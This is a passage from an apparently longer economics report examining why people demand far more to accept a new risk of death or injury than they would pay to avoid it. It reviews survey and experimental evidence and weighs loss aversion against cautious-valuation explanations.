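More than 90 of the 510 respondents said that no finite sum would be enough. Their answers made an ordinary average impossible to calculate, so Guria and colleagues counted every refusal, and every sum above $20,000, as $20,000. The average WTA was then $6,280 and the average WTP was $1,672, a ratio of 3.8. They conclude that WTA was at least three or four times WTP.

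That conclusion is deliberately cautious, and the average behind it depends heavily on the ceiling. The 90 refusals, counted at $20,000 each, account for more than half of the $6,280 average. A ceiling of $50,000 would have raised the average WTA by at least $5,000 without anyone changing their answer. The median doesn't have this problem, because a refusal counts only as an answer near the top and needs no dollar figure. So 8.2 better describes the typical respondents, and 3.8 is a lower estimate for anyone who wants an average.

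The other half of the sample, 501 people, provides a check. Their median WTA was $3,000 for the 20% rise, and their median WTP was $600 for the 50% fall. They wanted five times as much to accept the rise as they would pay for a fall two and a half times as large. Scaling their WTP down proportionally to match a 20% change gives a ratio of 12.5 for the medians and 5.8 for the capped averages.

It matters for compensation that no firm or government agency makes the roads more dangerous in the interviews. The household picks an area and saves money by living there. Guria and colleagues point out that in surveys about transport policy, people may say that no amount is acceptable to show their disapproval of officials who put them at risk. This scenario has no such officials, yet the gap is large and roughly one person in six refuses outright. People seem able to object strongly to the 20% rise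 without having anyone to blame. Some respondents may have been unwilling to trade their children's safety for cheaper rent, since the question covered the whole household.

### Comparing the ratios

Researchers rarely ask about a rise in risk in surveys. When Perry-Duxbury and colleagues searched the database Scopus in 2016 for work on safety, security and the reduction of risk, they got about 1,400 hits for "willingness to pay" and about 260 for "willingness to accept". All 33 papers they reviewed measure the value of making people safer.

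The New Zealand survey deserves the most weight of those described here. It compares equal changes in a familiar danger, its respondents had time to think, and its median doesn't depend on an invented sum for the people who refused. For a small rise in an everyday risk, a ratio of about 8 is a reasonable central figure, and 4 is a cautious one. Both imply a gap far larger than the few percent that standard theory allows.

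Neither number can be reliably applied to other risks, because the ratios vary too much between surveys and, in Greensboro, between pairs of injuries from the same range of products. Refusal rates also vary widely, from about 18% in New Zealand to 77% in one of the insecticide groups, even though the New Zealanders were considering death as well as injury. The New Zealand rate may be lower because road travel is more familiar than chemical poisoning, or because the respondents had practised making such choices, but the two surveys differ in too many ways to identify the reason.

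All of these sums are also hypothetical. Nobody in New Zealand moved house, and nobody in Greensboro took home the more dangerous bottle.

| Study | Risk | Sample | WTA/WTP ratio | Share refusing any sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler (1980) | 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal disease | Unknown | 50, from one typical pair of answers | Unknown |
| Toubia and colleagues | 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal disease | 2,058 people across three versions | About 110, estimated from steps on a ladder | No option to refuse |
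| Viscusi and colleagues | 1 in 10,000 chance of each of two injuries per bottle | 1,519 shoppers | 6.5 to 42.5, among people who named a sum | 61.5% to 77.2% |
| Guria and colleagues, equal changes | 20% rise or fall in a household's road risk | 510 people | 8.2 for medians, 3.8 for capped averages | About 18% |
| Guria and colleagues, unequal changes | 20% rise or 50% fall in a household's road risk | 501 people | 12.5 for medians, 5.8 for capped averages, both scaled for size | Unknown |

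## Does the gap survive real money, experience and better survey questions?

A large gap in a hypothetical survey may come from the survey itself. Respondents who will never receive the money lose nothing by naming a huge sum, and hardly anyone has practice selling a risk. If these are the causes, the gap should shrink when the money is real and when people have experience. Economists have run hundreds of experiments that bear on this, mostly with goods far less serious than a risk of death.

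### The average gap

In *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (1999; journal version 2002), Horowitz and McConnell reviewed the 45 studies that they also used to test the income effect. Across 201 experiments, with goods ranging from chocolates and pens to nuclear waste sites and contaminated sandwiches, WTA was on average 7.17 times WTP.

| Type of good | Average WTA/WTP | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Public and non-market goods, such as clear air | 10.41 | 46 |
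| Health and safety | 10.06 | 32 |
| Ordinary private goods, such as mugs | 2.92 | 59 |
| Lotteries for money | 2.10 | 25 |
| Receiving money or goods sooner or later | 1.95 | 39 |

The gap is larger for goods that are less like things people buy in shops. Health and safety have one of the largest gaps, at 10.06, but the Greensboro survey of household chemicals is one of the studies behind that figure, so it does not independently confirm the survey's results.

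A few very high ratios also pull these averages up. Half of the experiments had a ratio of 2.60 or less and three quarters had 6.12 or less, but the highest was 113. Horowitz and McConnell had already discarded a ratio of 2,858 from the first round of an experiment on salmonella. Including it would have raised a simple average of 202 experiments by about 14.

Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, gave such extremes less influence by analysing the logarithm of each ratio. Averaging logarithms and converting the result back gives a geometric mean. Suppose one study finds a ratio of 2 and another finds 18:

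Arithmetic mean = (2 + 18)/2 = 10

Geometric mean = √(2 × 18) = 6

The arithmetic mean is higher than the geometric mean unless all the ratios are equal. It also depends on which sum the researcher divides by the other. If she divided WTP by WTA, she would get 1/2 and 1/18, which average 0.28, implying that WTA was 3.6 times WTP instead of 10 times. With the geometric mean, WTA is 6 times WTP whichever way she divides.

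Tunçel and Hammitt found an overall ratio of 3.28, with 6.23 for environmental goods and 5.09 for health and safety, according to Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues (2020) in *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services*. Much of the drop from about 7 in Horowitz and McConnell's older review to about 3 probably comes from the use of a different kind of average rather than from better experiments, since the median experiment in the older review had a ratio of only 2.60. The reviews do disagree about the trend. Horowitz and McConnell found that the ratio rose slightly over thirty years, perhaps because researchers had learned where to look for a gap. Tunçel and Hammitt found smaller gaps in more recent studies, and changes in study design explained only part of the decline.

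Rotteveel and colleagues found much smaller ratios for health care. They reviewed 13 papers on services such as visits to a family doctor, methadone treatment and care by relatives, and obtained individual respondents' answers from six of the papers. Their main estimate was 1.86.

That estimate leaves out everybody who answered zero, because zero has no logarithm. These people made up 14% of the sample, and most of them gave zero as their WTP. Leaving them out had the largest effect in the study of methadone treatment, where 60% of patients gave at least one zero. Without those patients, the ratio of average WTA to average WTP fell from 3.13 to 1.30. When Rotteveel and colleagues kept these people in the combined data and replaced their zeros with small positive sums, the overall estimate rose from 1.86 to between 7.5 and 10.4, depending on the sum.

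Neither treatment is obviously right. A patient might be willing to pay nothing for a service but want €20 to give it up. Her ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay is then 40 if the analyst counts her zero as 50 cents, and 80 if he counts it as 25. The right treatment depends on why she wrote zero. She may see no value in the service, or she may object to paying for it.

Even without this problem, 1.86 would be a poor guide to imposed risk, because it concerns small, familiar things such as an hour of care or an appointment with a nurse. Tunçel and Hammitt's figure for health and safety, 5.09, drew on 11 studies. The seven that Rotteveel and colleagues did not include were mostly about traffic, workplace and product safety, and generally had larger ratios. So 5.09 is more relevant to a new hazard, although it too mixes health care with safety.

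### Real money and honest prices

Horowitz and McConnell found no significant difference between experiments with real payments and hypothetical ones, but their results don't rule out a large difference. In their main calculation, the ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay was about 7 points lower with real money, though the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In another version of the calculation, the difference almost vanished.

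Even when real money is at stake, a seller may ask for more than she would accept. An incentive-compatible method has real consequences and makes stating one's true value the best answer. In one such method, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, a woman who would sell her mug for $6 writes down an asking price, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise, she keeps it.

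Suppose she bluffs and writes $8. If the experimenter draws $7, she keeps a mug worth $6 to her instead of getting $7. If she writes $4 and he draws $5, she has to sell for less than the mug is worth to her. Her answer affects whether she sells but not the price she gets, so she can only lose by misstating the mug's value to her.

The two big reviews disagree about how incentive-compatible methods affect the gap. Horowitz and McConnell found that these methods were associated with higher ratios, by more than 10 points in the main calculation, while Tunçel and Hammitt found significantly smaller gaps. Tunçel and Hammitt's result is more believable because Horowitz and McConnell analysed the ratios themselves, so a few extreme experiments could have driven their estimate. Horowitz and McConnell's own evidence was also mixed, since single yes-or-no questions, which they also regard as incentive-compatible,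 were associated with somewhat lower ratios.

The reviews also agree that weak methods do not account for the whole gap and that students have smaller gaps than other people. Because laboratory experiments so often use students, their results may understate the gap in the general public.

The gap also depends on details of study design. In *Effects of study design characteristics on the WTA–WTP disparity*, Sayman and Öncüler (2005) found smaller gaps when researchers raised or lowered an offer step by step, and when the same people answered both the WTP and the WTA question. The gap was larger when people paid out of their own pockets than when they paid indirectly, for example through taxes.

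### Practice

The gap may also arise because people misunderstand an unfamiliar procedure. Someone who has learned to ask a high opening price when selling a used car may do the same in an experiment, where it can only hurt her. To test this explanation, Plott and Zeiler (2005) trained people in the pricing procedure, let them practise and kept their answers anonymous. They found no significant gap for mugs. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) reported that they had confirmed this result, but that a gap persisted for lotteries under the same procedures.

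Yechiam, Ashby and Pachur (2016), in *Who's biased?*, also found a gap for lotteries. They combined 35 articles in which people priced lotteries with money prizes, and selling prices exceeded buying prices by more than half a standard deviation. People don't grow fond of lottery tickets as they might of mugs, and a person who sells a ticket loses nothing that money cannot replace.

Researchers can also use lotteries to check which price is distorted. A ticket with a 50% chance of $10 has an expected value of $5, the average it would pay over many draws. Yechiam and colleagues found that sellers' prices were closer to expected value than buyers' prices. This counts against the common assumption that WTP is sensible and WTA is inflated. But the finding isn't conclusive, because two errors may cancel out in the sellers' prices. Dislike of risk could push both prices below expected value, and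 reluctance to lose the ticket could push the seller's price back up.

Repeating an experiment sometimes narrows the gap. Horowitz and McConnell found the strongest evidence in the work of Shogren and colleagues. Across five experiments with about 60 people in total, the ratio fell between the first and middle rounds for mugs and for contaminated sandwiches. Brookshire and Coursey's evidence is less convincing. They told sellers how much money was in a compensation fund, then repeated the bidding until the sellers' demands fitted within the fund or five rounds had been completed, so a fall in WTA is unsurprising. At least two other studies reported no decline with repetition.

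Tunçel and Hammitt, who had more studies to draw on, concluded that the gap was smaller when people had valued the good before, either in real markets or in repeated trials. This is good evidence that inexperience contributes to the gap, but its practical use is limited because, as Horowitz and McConnell point out, people have no practice in the public decisions for which the ratio matters most. Residents near a new chemical works, for example, would face one decision about one risk and may be asked about it only once.

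### Workers who change jobs

Workers have experience of both real pay and real risks of death. In *Willingness to accept equals willingness to pay for labor market estimates of the value of a statistical life* (2014), Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak followed workers as they changed jobs. A worker who moves to a more dangerous job usually wants higher pay, and the increase gives an estimate of WTA. The pay a worker gives up for a safer job gives an estimate of WTP. Tracking the same people also helps to separate the effect of danger on pay from that of skill, since workers take most of their skills with them.

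Kniesner and his co-authors found no statistically significant difference in VSL between moves to more dangerous jobs and moves to safer ones. This is the best evidence that the gap disappears in real life, but a labour market could produce the same result even if every worker had a large gap.

Suppose employers pay $1,000 a year for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and three workers each want three times as much to take on this risk as they would pay to remove it:

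| Worker | Would pay | Would accept | What she does | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $300 | $900 | Takes a riskier job | +$1,000 |
| Beth | $500 | $1,500 | Stays where she is | None |
| Carol | $1,200 | $3,600 | Takes a safer job | −$1,000 |

An economist who compared the two moves would find a $1,000 change in pay in each direction, and so a ratio of 1. The change in pay measures what employers offer for danger, not the least a worker would accept to take on the risk or the most they would give up to avoid it. The comparison also omits Beth, who stayed in her job because of the gap between those two amounts.

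The result is useful to a government that wants to know the going rate for accepting danger at work, but it is a poor guide to what people would need to accept a risk they did not choose. Ana took the riskier job because $1,000 was more than enough for her. A new hazard next door would also expose Beth and Carol, and $1,000 would not compensate either of them. Workers can also inspect a job, ask about its dangers and quit. Residents may have to sell their homes to get away, and those who would ask for the most money cannot simply leave the risk to somebody else.

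### When people believe the offer

Most evidence on imposed risk will have to come from surveys, because researchers can't expose people to a serious danger to find out what they would charge. Whittington and colleagues argue that respondents have a reason to answer truthfully if they think the money may really be paid and their answers may influence the decision. A survey can meet both conditions by asking residents to vote on whether the chemical works should open, with $500 a year for every household, or be stopped by the authorities. Anyone who wants more than $500 a year does best to vote against opening. Whittington and colleagues expect this to work for WTA as it does for WTP, but in 2016 they knew of no published research that had extended the formal theory to WTA.

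An open question such as "What is the least you would accept?" gives people more room to answer strategically. Someone who thinks a scheme is certain to go ahead may name a high figure to push up the payment. Someone who wants the scheme but fears it will be too expensive may name a low figure now and ask for more later. Whittington and colleagues describe both motives for programmes that pay landowners to protect the environment, and do not know which is stronger. For an unwelcome hazard the first is probably stronger, since a resident whose high figure stops the project has lost nothing she wanted.

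Survey respondents may not believe they would be paid. People are used to special taxes and fees, so they can imagine paying for a cleaner lake, but few have ever received a cheque for putting up with a dirtier one. If respondents don't expect the money to arrive, their answers reflect distrust as well as dislike of the risk. When a survey offers only cash, some people may also refuse who would have accepted a new park. Whittington and colleagues cite research by Mansfield, Van Houtven and Huber, who found that people preferred public goods to money as compensation for a nuisance near their homes.

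Respondents also have their own beliefs about the danger. Suppose an interviewer tells a villager that the works would raise her annual risk of death from 1 to 2 in 10,000, but she believes it is already 5 in 10,000. She may reject the description, or price some other change that makes more sense to her. Interviewers can reduce this problem by first asking people what they think their present risk is.

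### Counting people who refuse

No survey method eliminates all refusals, and how analysts handle them can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Some of the studies in Horowitz and McConnell's review dropped respondents who said they would never accept the trade, as the Greensboro researchers did. In a national safety survey by Jones-Lee, Hammerton and Philips, 81% of respondents gave this answer, and Horowitz and McConnell left the study out of their calculations because so few people had named a price.

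In the New Zealand road survey, the average depended heavily on the dollar figure substituted for each refusal, while the median could be calculated without one. But a median can hide how many people refuse. If 70 of 100 villagers would accept a minimum of $1,000 a year to live beside the works and the other 30 refuse any sum, the median is $1,000, yet paying everybody that amount would leave 30 people uncompensated. A report on such a survey should therefore give the share who refuse alongside any average or median.

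Yes-or-no questions make refusals easier to handle because nobody has to name a price. Researchers can offer different sums to different groups and see how the share who accept rises with the offer. If 50% accept $1,000, 68% accept $10,000 and 70% accept $100,000, raising the offer above $10,000 makes little difference, and close to 30% either would refuse any realistic sum or do not believe the offer. Researchers can report that share without making up a dollar value for those people's answers.

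Survey designers still need to find out why people refuse. Rotteveel and colleagues recommend a follow-up question for anyone who answers zero, to separate people who didn't understand the task, people who were protesting, people whose value was below the lowest option, and people who saw no value in the good. A similar question would work for people who refuse compensation. A villager who refuses $5,000 may want $50,000, may doubt that the company will pay, or may think it has no right to put her in danger at any price. Only the first reason is about the size of the offer. Analysts who discard the other two as bad data may be excluding the people whose consent would be hardest to obtain.

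### How much of the gap is method?

Study methods probably account for most of the extreme ratios. The ratio of 2,858 came from the first round of an experiment in which the ratio later fell, and the ratio of about 110 for the fatal disease came from a single answer given without training, on an uneven scale, so there is no good reason to multiply anyone's compensation by ratios like these.

The more moderate gaps for safety are harder to dismiss. The New Zealand survey asked the same people both questions and adjusted its offers step by step, two features that Sayman and Öncüler associate with smaller gaps. It still produced a cautious estimate of 4 for the ratio and a central estimate of 8. Tunçel and Hammitt's ratio of 5.09 for health and safety falls between them. A range of 4 to 8 is therefore a fair summary of what people say about small safety risks in a reasonably careful survey.

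Real payments and an incentive-compatible method would probably lower that range, if the later review is right about their effect. Nobody can say by how much, because the experiments with real money mostly involve mugs, lotteries and other minor goods. But the effect would have to be very large to reduce a ratio of 4 to the gap of a few percent that standard theory allows for small risks. Even money lotteries, which have some of the smallest gaps, have a ratio of around 2 in Horowitz and McConnell's review. At least part of the gap for safety therefore very likely comes from how people value losses and danger.

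## Do loss aversion and the endowment effect explain the gap?

Economists most often explain the gap by loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Standard theory assumes that people care only about where they end up, such as how much money they have and how much risk they face. Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, proposed that people also care about how each outcome compares with a reference point, usually their present situation. The parts of a trade that make them worse off then count for more than the parts that make them better off. The symbol λ stands for the weight on losses divided by the weight on gains, so if λ is 2, losing $10 matters as much as gaining $20.

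Loss aversion affects WTP and WTA differently because someone who pays for safety loses money, while someone who accepts money for a new risk loses safety.

### From loss aversion to a ratio

Let v be the sum of money that a person would find exactly as good as some extra safety if she could have either one for free. When she buys the safety, she gains something worth v and loses her payment, which counts λ times over. The most she will pay is therefore v/λ. When she sells the safety, she gains the payment and loses something worth v, which again counts λ times over, so the least she will accept is λv. Her ratio is:

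WTA/WTP = λv ÷ (v/λ) = λ²

But she may not see her payment as a loss. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, argue that people don't feel they are losing the money they spend on normal purchases unless the price seems unusually high. If she doesn't see her payment as a loss, she will pay the full v, and the ratio is only λ.

The table works out both cases for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, with a v of $1,000 and a λ of 2.

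| How the buyer sees her payment | WTP | WTA | WTA/WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a loss | $500 | $2,000 | 4 |
| Not as a loss | $1,000 | $2,000 | 2 |

Unlike the income effect, loss aversion produces a proportional gap that does not shrink as the risk gets smaller, because people weigh even a small loss from the reference point more heavily than an equal gain. If the risk were 1 in a million, v would be about $10, and she would still ask two or four times as much as she would pay.

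A conventional value for λ is 2. Kahneman and his co-authors put it at about 2 for small and moderate sums of money, and a later review of more than 150 studies found an average of 1.96. Loss aversion of this strength predicts a WTA/WTP ratio between 2 and 4, but reasonably careful surveys of safety find ratios between 4 and 8. To produce the New Zealand road survey's median ratio of 8.2, λ would have to be about 2.9 if people see payments as losses, and 8.2 if they don't.

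The calculation assumes that value rises in proportion to money. If each further dollar matters slightly less than the last, the same λ gives a larger ratio. For example, if a sum x has value x^0.8, a λ of 2 gives a ratio of 5.7 instead of 4. A defender of loss aversion can therefore match almost any ratio by choosing λ and the curve to fit, so a good fit is weak evidence. A better test is to measure people's loss aversion in some other way and see whether it predicts their gap.

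### Mugs, tokens and choosers

The endowment effect is a pattern in behaviour, and loss aversion is one possible explanation for it. Evidence that the endowment effect exists therefore does not show that loss aversion causes it.

The best-known evidence for the endowment effect comes from Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. In the first experiment, 44 students at Cornell University began by trading tokens. The experimenters told each student how much cash a token was worth to them, and the amount varied between students. They gave tokens to half of the students and let the other half buy. The students had no reason to want a token except for the cash, so about half of the 22 tokens, or 11, should have changed hands in each round. Over three rounds, the students made 12, 11 and 10 trades.

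They then gave a university coffee mug, which cost $6 in the bookstore, to every other student and ran four more markets under the same rules. They would carry out the trades from only one market, chosen at random afterward. Since they had handed out the mugs without regard to who liked mugs, about 11 should again have changed hands. The students made four trades in the first market, one in the second and two in each of the others. The median owner wanted $5.25, and the median buyer would pay at most $2.25 to $2.75.

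The tokens make this experiment persuasive, because if the students had misunderstood the forms or bluffed out of habit, they should have made too few trades in tokens as well. However, Plott and Zeiler found no gap for mugs after fuller training, which leaves some doubt about how much the procedure contributed to the original gap.

In two further experiments, Kahneman and his co-authors tested whether sellers or buyers were responsible for the gap. They added a third group, the choosers, who had no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Choosers and sellers face the same outcomes, since each goes home with either a mug or cash, and they differ only in that sellers already have the mug.

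| University | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers | Seller/chooser | Chooser/buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Fraser (77 students) | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| British Columbia (117 students) | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 | 2.0 | 1.75 |

In the loss-aversion account, the chooser's price is v, because she stands to gain either way. Sellers at both universities asked for about twice the choosers' price, which fits a λ of 2 for losing a mug. Buyers at Simon Fraser offered nearly as much as choosers, so they hardly seem to have felt the payment as a loss, and the ratio of sellers' to buyers' prices was 2.5. Buyers at British Columbia offered much less than choosers, and the ratio was 3.5, closer to λ². Kahneman et al. conclude that the endowment effect is mainly a problem for sellers, but the British Columbia results support this less well than the Simon Fraser results.

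Owners seem to ask for more because owning something makes them more reluctant to give it up, not because it makes them like the thing more. In another experiment, by George Loewenstein and Kahneman, 56% of students who had received a pen chose to keep it instead of taking two chocolate bars, while only 24% of other students chose the pen. Yet the owners did not rate pens as more attractive gifts than the others did.

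These results are what loss aversion would lead one to expect, but none of the experiments measured loss aversion separately.

### Is it the money or the risk?

For a new hazard, the loss-aversion account does not specify whether the loss that matters is of money or of safety. Buying safety raises a person's costs and lowers her risk, and selling it does the reverse. Because cost and risk change together, an ordinary comparison of WTP and WTA can't show whether people are reacting to the money or the danger.

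Viscusi and Huber (2012), in *Reference-Dependent Valuations of Risk*, separated them by asking about all four combinations. They surveyed a nationally representative US sample of 4,745 adults, each from a different household. The risk was a stomach illness from tap water that lasts about a week, and respondents learned that about 50 in 1,000 people get it each year. Each person saw only one combination. Someone in the WTA group, for example, might choose between her present water and a treatment that would cut her annual bill by $100 but raise the risk to 70 in 1,000. The survey then improved the option she had rejected, or worsened the one she had chosen, until she switched or had no preference.

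The third column of the table shows what simple loss aversion predicts for a 1-in-1,000 change in the risk of illness. It uses a λ of 2 for both money and risk, treats payments as losses, and sets v at $25 so that the first row fits exactly. The last column shows the averages that Viscusi and Huber estimated.

| Choice | What changes | Prediction with λ = 2 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay more for safer water (WTP) | Bill up, risk down | $12.50 | $12.50 |
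| Pay more to stop the water getting riskier | Bill up or risk up | $25.00 | $12.52 |
| Take either safer water or a lower bill | Risk down or bill down | $25.00 | $22.80 |
| Accept riskier water for a lower bill (WTA) | Bill down, risk up | $50.00 | $57.10 |

The prediction fits three rows well and one badly. It implies that people choosing between a higher bill and a higher risk, who lose something either way, would pay about twice as much as people buying an improvement, but the two groups paid the same.

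Viscusi and Huber suggest that when bills are rising, people worry so much about the cost that they stop treating a rise in risk differently from a fall. Or the reference point may have moved. In the survey, this group was told that ageing pipes, growing demand or pollution would make their water riskier unless they paid. Some of them may have taken the riskier water as their starting point and seen the payment as the price of an improvement.

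The second and fourth rows concern the same rise in risk, yet people wanted 4.6 times as much to accept it as they would pay to prevent it. An official who asks villagers what they would pay to stop a chemical works from opening may therefore get a figure close to their WTP for an ordinary improvement in safety, even though the works would make them less safe.

Viscusi and Huber conclude that the gap is largely due to money, but they do not put a percentage on it. Their estimates don't give a single answer, because the share depends on which direction one changes first:

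- Starting from the WTP of $12.50, turning the higher bill into a lower one raises the value to $22.80, and then turning the lower risk into a higher one raises it to $57.10. Money accounts for 23% of the gap and risk for 77%.
- Changing the risk first adds two cents, and then changing the bill adds the other $44.58. Money accounts for almost 100% of the gap.

The average of the two is about 60% for money, which supports their conclusion only weakly. The survey shows more clearly that the two effects work together. People demanded extra for a rise in risk only when they were gaining money in return.

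The size of the gap is also uncertain. In the raw answers, average WTA was $17.38 and average WTP was $8.30, a ratio of 2.1. The ratio of 4.6 comes from a statistical model that allows for people whose true values lay beyond the end of the survey's scale. The WTA group probably included many such people, so the adjustment is reasonable, but it more than doubles the ratio. The survey gives stronger evidence about income effects. The largest change in cost that anyone considered was $120, and being that much poorer would have changed the average respondent's valuation by less than a cent.

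### A gap without loss aversion

If loss aversion causes the gap, the most loss-averse people should have the largest gaps. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) tested this in four representative surveys of about 4,000 American adults, with real payments.

Each person bought and sold lottery tickets, such as a ticket with a 50% chance of about $10. On average, people asked for 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and would pay 68% to buy it, or about $4.50 and $3.40 for that ticket. About 58% asked more than they would pay, 12% named equal prices, and 30% would pay more than they asked.

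Chapman and colleagues also measured each person's loss aversion in three ways, using separate gambles in which people could win or lose money. Lottery tickets suit this test because their outcomes are in dollars, like those of the gambles, so the same λ should apply to both. Two of the measures were almost unrelated to the WTA/WTP ratio. On the third, more loss-averse people had smaller gaps, the opposite of the prediction, although Chapman and colleagues think the form of the question caused this.

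Careless answers do not seem to have hidden a real relationship here. Chapman and colleagues measured most things twice, found that the two answers usually agreed fairly well, and corrected statistically for the remaining error. The result was much the same when they left out people who had rushed or failed attention checks.

They also found almost no correlation (about −0.1) between a person's WTA and her WTP. Under the loss-aversion account, people who like a ticket more should name higher prices in both roles, while people who are more loss-averse should name a lower price as buyers and a higher or unchanged price as sellers. These effects could cancel out and leave almost no correlation, but only by coincidence.

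If WTP and WTA are also uncorrelated across people for safety, a government could not compensate each person correctly by surveying their WTP and multiplying it by 4 or 8. The total might be about right, but many people would get too much or too little, because those who would pay the most for safety are not necessarily those who would ask the most to give it up.

*Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) raises the more basic problem that many people are not loss-averse at all. In the study, 1,000 American adults were offered a gamble with an equal chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Someone who weighs losses and gains equally would decline it, and a loss-averse person would have even more reason to. Yet 60% accepted, compared with 28% of a group of students. Fondness for gambling alone does not explain this, since only 39% of the adults preferred a 50%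 chance of $15 to a certain $5.90.

The same study gave 3,000 adults longer series of choices and found that about half of the population is loss-tolerant, with a λ below 1. The simple account predicts that these people would ask less to sell something than they would pay to buy it. Someone with a λ of 0.8, for example, should have a WTA/WTP ratio between 0.64 and 0.8. Loss aversion alone therefore seems unlikely to produce a gap in 58% of the population.

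The two studies are not independent, because the 3,000 adults also took part in the lottery-ticket surveys. The sums were small, and the survey gave people the points they stood to lose. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* reports no sign that being given the points made people gamble more freely, but someone who will risk $12 she received a few minutes earlier may still be very unwilling to give up some of her safety.

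### What defenders can say

Other studies, however, have found this relationship. Simon Gächter, Eric Johnson and Andreas Herrmann (2021) measured loss aversion among non-students in Germany, both in gambles and in trading a physical object, and found a strong positive correlation between the two measures. Mark Dean and Pietro Ortoleva, who also worked on the lottery-ticket study, had earlier found a positive relationship among students at Brown University.

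The Brown result may reflect who took part. The American surveys showed hints of a positive relationship between the endowment effect and loss aversion in gambles among people with the highest scores on a short intelligence test, and among students at the University of Pittsburgh. That can't explain the German result, but Dietmar Fehr and Dorothea Kübler later found no relationship in a representative German sample, using a simple test of whether people would exchange what they had. The evidence now leans against a close link in the general public, though the German studies had different results.

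Defenders can also argue that λ varies with what is lost. A person might not mind losing $12 but hate losing a mug, and hate losing her health even more. Chapman and colleagues accept that λ may differ between money and goods, which is why they used lottery tickets. Their results are therefore strong evidence that loss aversion doesn't cause the gap for lottery tickets, but much weaker evidence about mugs or safety.

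This reply protects the theory, but if every good has its own λ, and that λ can be estimated only from the gap, then saying that loss aversion causes the gap adds nothing to saying that the gap exists. To support the reply, researchers would need to measure how much people dislike losing safety without comparing WTA with WTP.

*Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) offers a version of the theory in which λ changes with the size of the transaction. It shows that if λ is fixed, nothing in the theory makes the gap close as transactions get larger. In the new version, the gap closes if λ falls toward 1 as trades become larger, more familiar or more like ordinary market exchange. The preprint contains proofs and a worked example but no new data, so it does not show that λ behaves this way, least of all for a risk of death.

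### Caution about one's own values

The main rival explanation is that people are often unsure what something is worth to them and act cautiously as a result. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Ortoleva set it out in a theory called Cautious Utility, published in 2024. Chapman and colleagues illustrate it with a person who thinks an object could be worth $2 or $5 to her. As a buyer, she worries about paying too much and offers no more than $2. As a seller, she worries about giving up something valuable and asks for at least $5. Her ratio is 2.5, even if she gives gains and losses equal weight.

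The same reasoning applies to risk. Few people know what an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death is worth to them. Someone who thinks it could be anything from $500 to $4,000 would pay $500 to remove the risk and ask $4,000 to take it on, a ratio of 8. In this account, the ratio is the top of her range divided by the bottom.

Caution explains why tokens with a stated cash value produce no gap, since nobody is unsure what they are worth. It also explains why unfamiliar goods have larger gaps than mugs, and why experience tends to reduce the gap. The choosers at Simon Fraser behaved like buyers for the same reason. A chooser who isn't sure that the mug is worth more than $3 will take the money if offered more than $3, just as a buyer with the same doubt will keep her money if the mug costs more than $3. WTA and WTP need not be correlated, because the top and bottom of a person's range need not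 be related.

The tap-water survey is harder to reconcile with caution. A cautious person who must accept either a higher bill or a higher risk should worry that the illness is worse than she thinks, and pay up to the most she thinks preventing it might be worth. Her payment should then be as high as her WTA, $57.10, but the estimate was $12.52. Loss aversion also overestimates this payment, but only by a factor of two. The result would not count against either theory if people had already come to see riskier water as normal, but nobody checked whether they had.

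The lottery-ticket surveys also didn't test caution directly. Chapman and colleagues found that caution and a few other theories were compatible with their results, and they say more work is needed to choose between them. A fair test would be to ask people how unsure they are about a risk's value before asking them to price it, and see whether the least certain people have the largest gaps.

Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick argue for another rival explanation, that people avoid bad deals. The owner of a mug that sells for $6 doesn't want to let it go for $3, even if $3 is all it is worth to her. This explains the gap for mugs but probably not for safety. A chance of dying from a neighbour's chemical works has no shop price, so people have nothing obvious to compare an offer with.

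### What carries over to a risk of death

The mug experiments support the conclusion that a person may ask for more to give up safety than she would pay to get it, simply because she already has it. Kahneman and his co-authors expect the endowment effect to be strongest for things that people own to use and cannot easily replace. Safety at home fits this description better than a mug does. But the ratios of 2.5 and 3.5 do not carry over to safety, because they depend on how people feel about mugs.

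The tap-water survey is closer to the problem of imposed risk because it involves an offer of money to accept a chance of harm. But the harm is a week of illness, which Viscusi and Huber chose partly because a temporary illness can be treated as equivalent to losing a sum of money. Death also changes what money is worth to a person, so money and risk could play quite different roles when the danger is fatal.

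The lottery results are mainly a warning for studies of safety. An analyst who finds a WTA/WTP ratio of 4 for safety should not conclude that loss aversion explains it just because squaring a λ of 2 from gambles over small sums also gives 4. The match could be a coincidence, as it seems to be for lottery tickets.

Researchers could measure loss aversion for safety without using money. They could ask one group how large a fall in the risk of dying from cancer would persuade them to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of dying on the road, and ask another group the same question with the two risks swapped. If both groups wanted a fall about twice as large as the rise, that would be good evidence for a λ of 2. If both accepted equal changes, loss aversion for safety could not be the cause of the gap. None of the studies described here did this.

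Even if loss aversion explains most of the ratio, it cannot easily explain why some people refuse any sum. It multiplies a person's price by λ, so any finite λ still gives a finite price. Someone who values a 1 in 10,000 risk at $1,000 would need a λ of more than 1,000 to turn down $1 million for taking it on. About 18% of respondents in the New Zealand survey, and most of the shoppers in Greensboro, said that no sum would be enough. Someone who can't put an upper limit on what the risk might be worth to her could give this answer out of caution, but it is at least as likely that many of these people were objecting to the trade itself.

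## How much of the gap comes from objection to being put at risk without consent?

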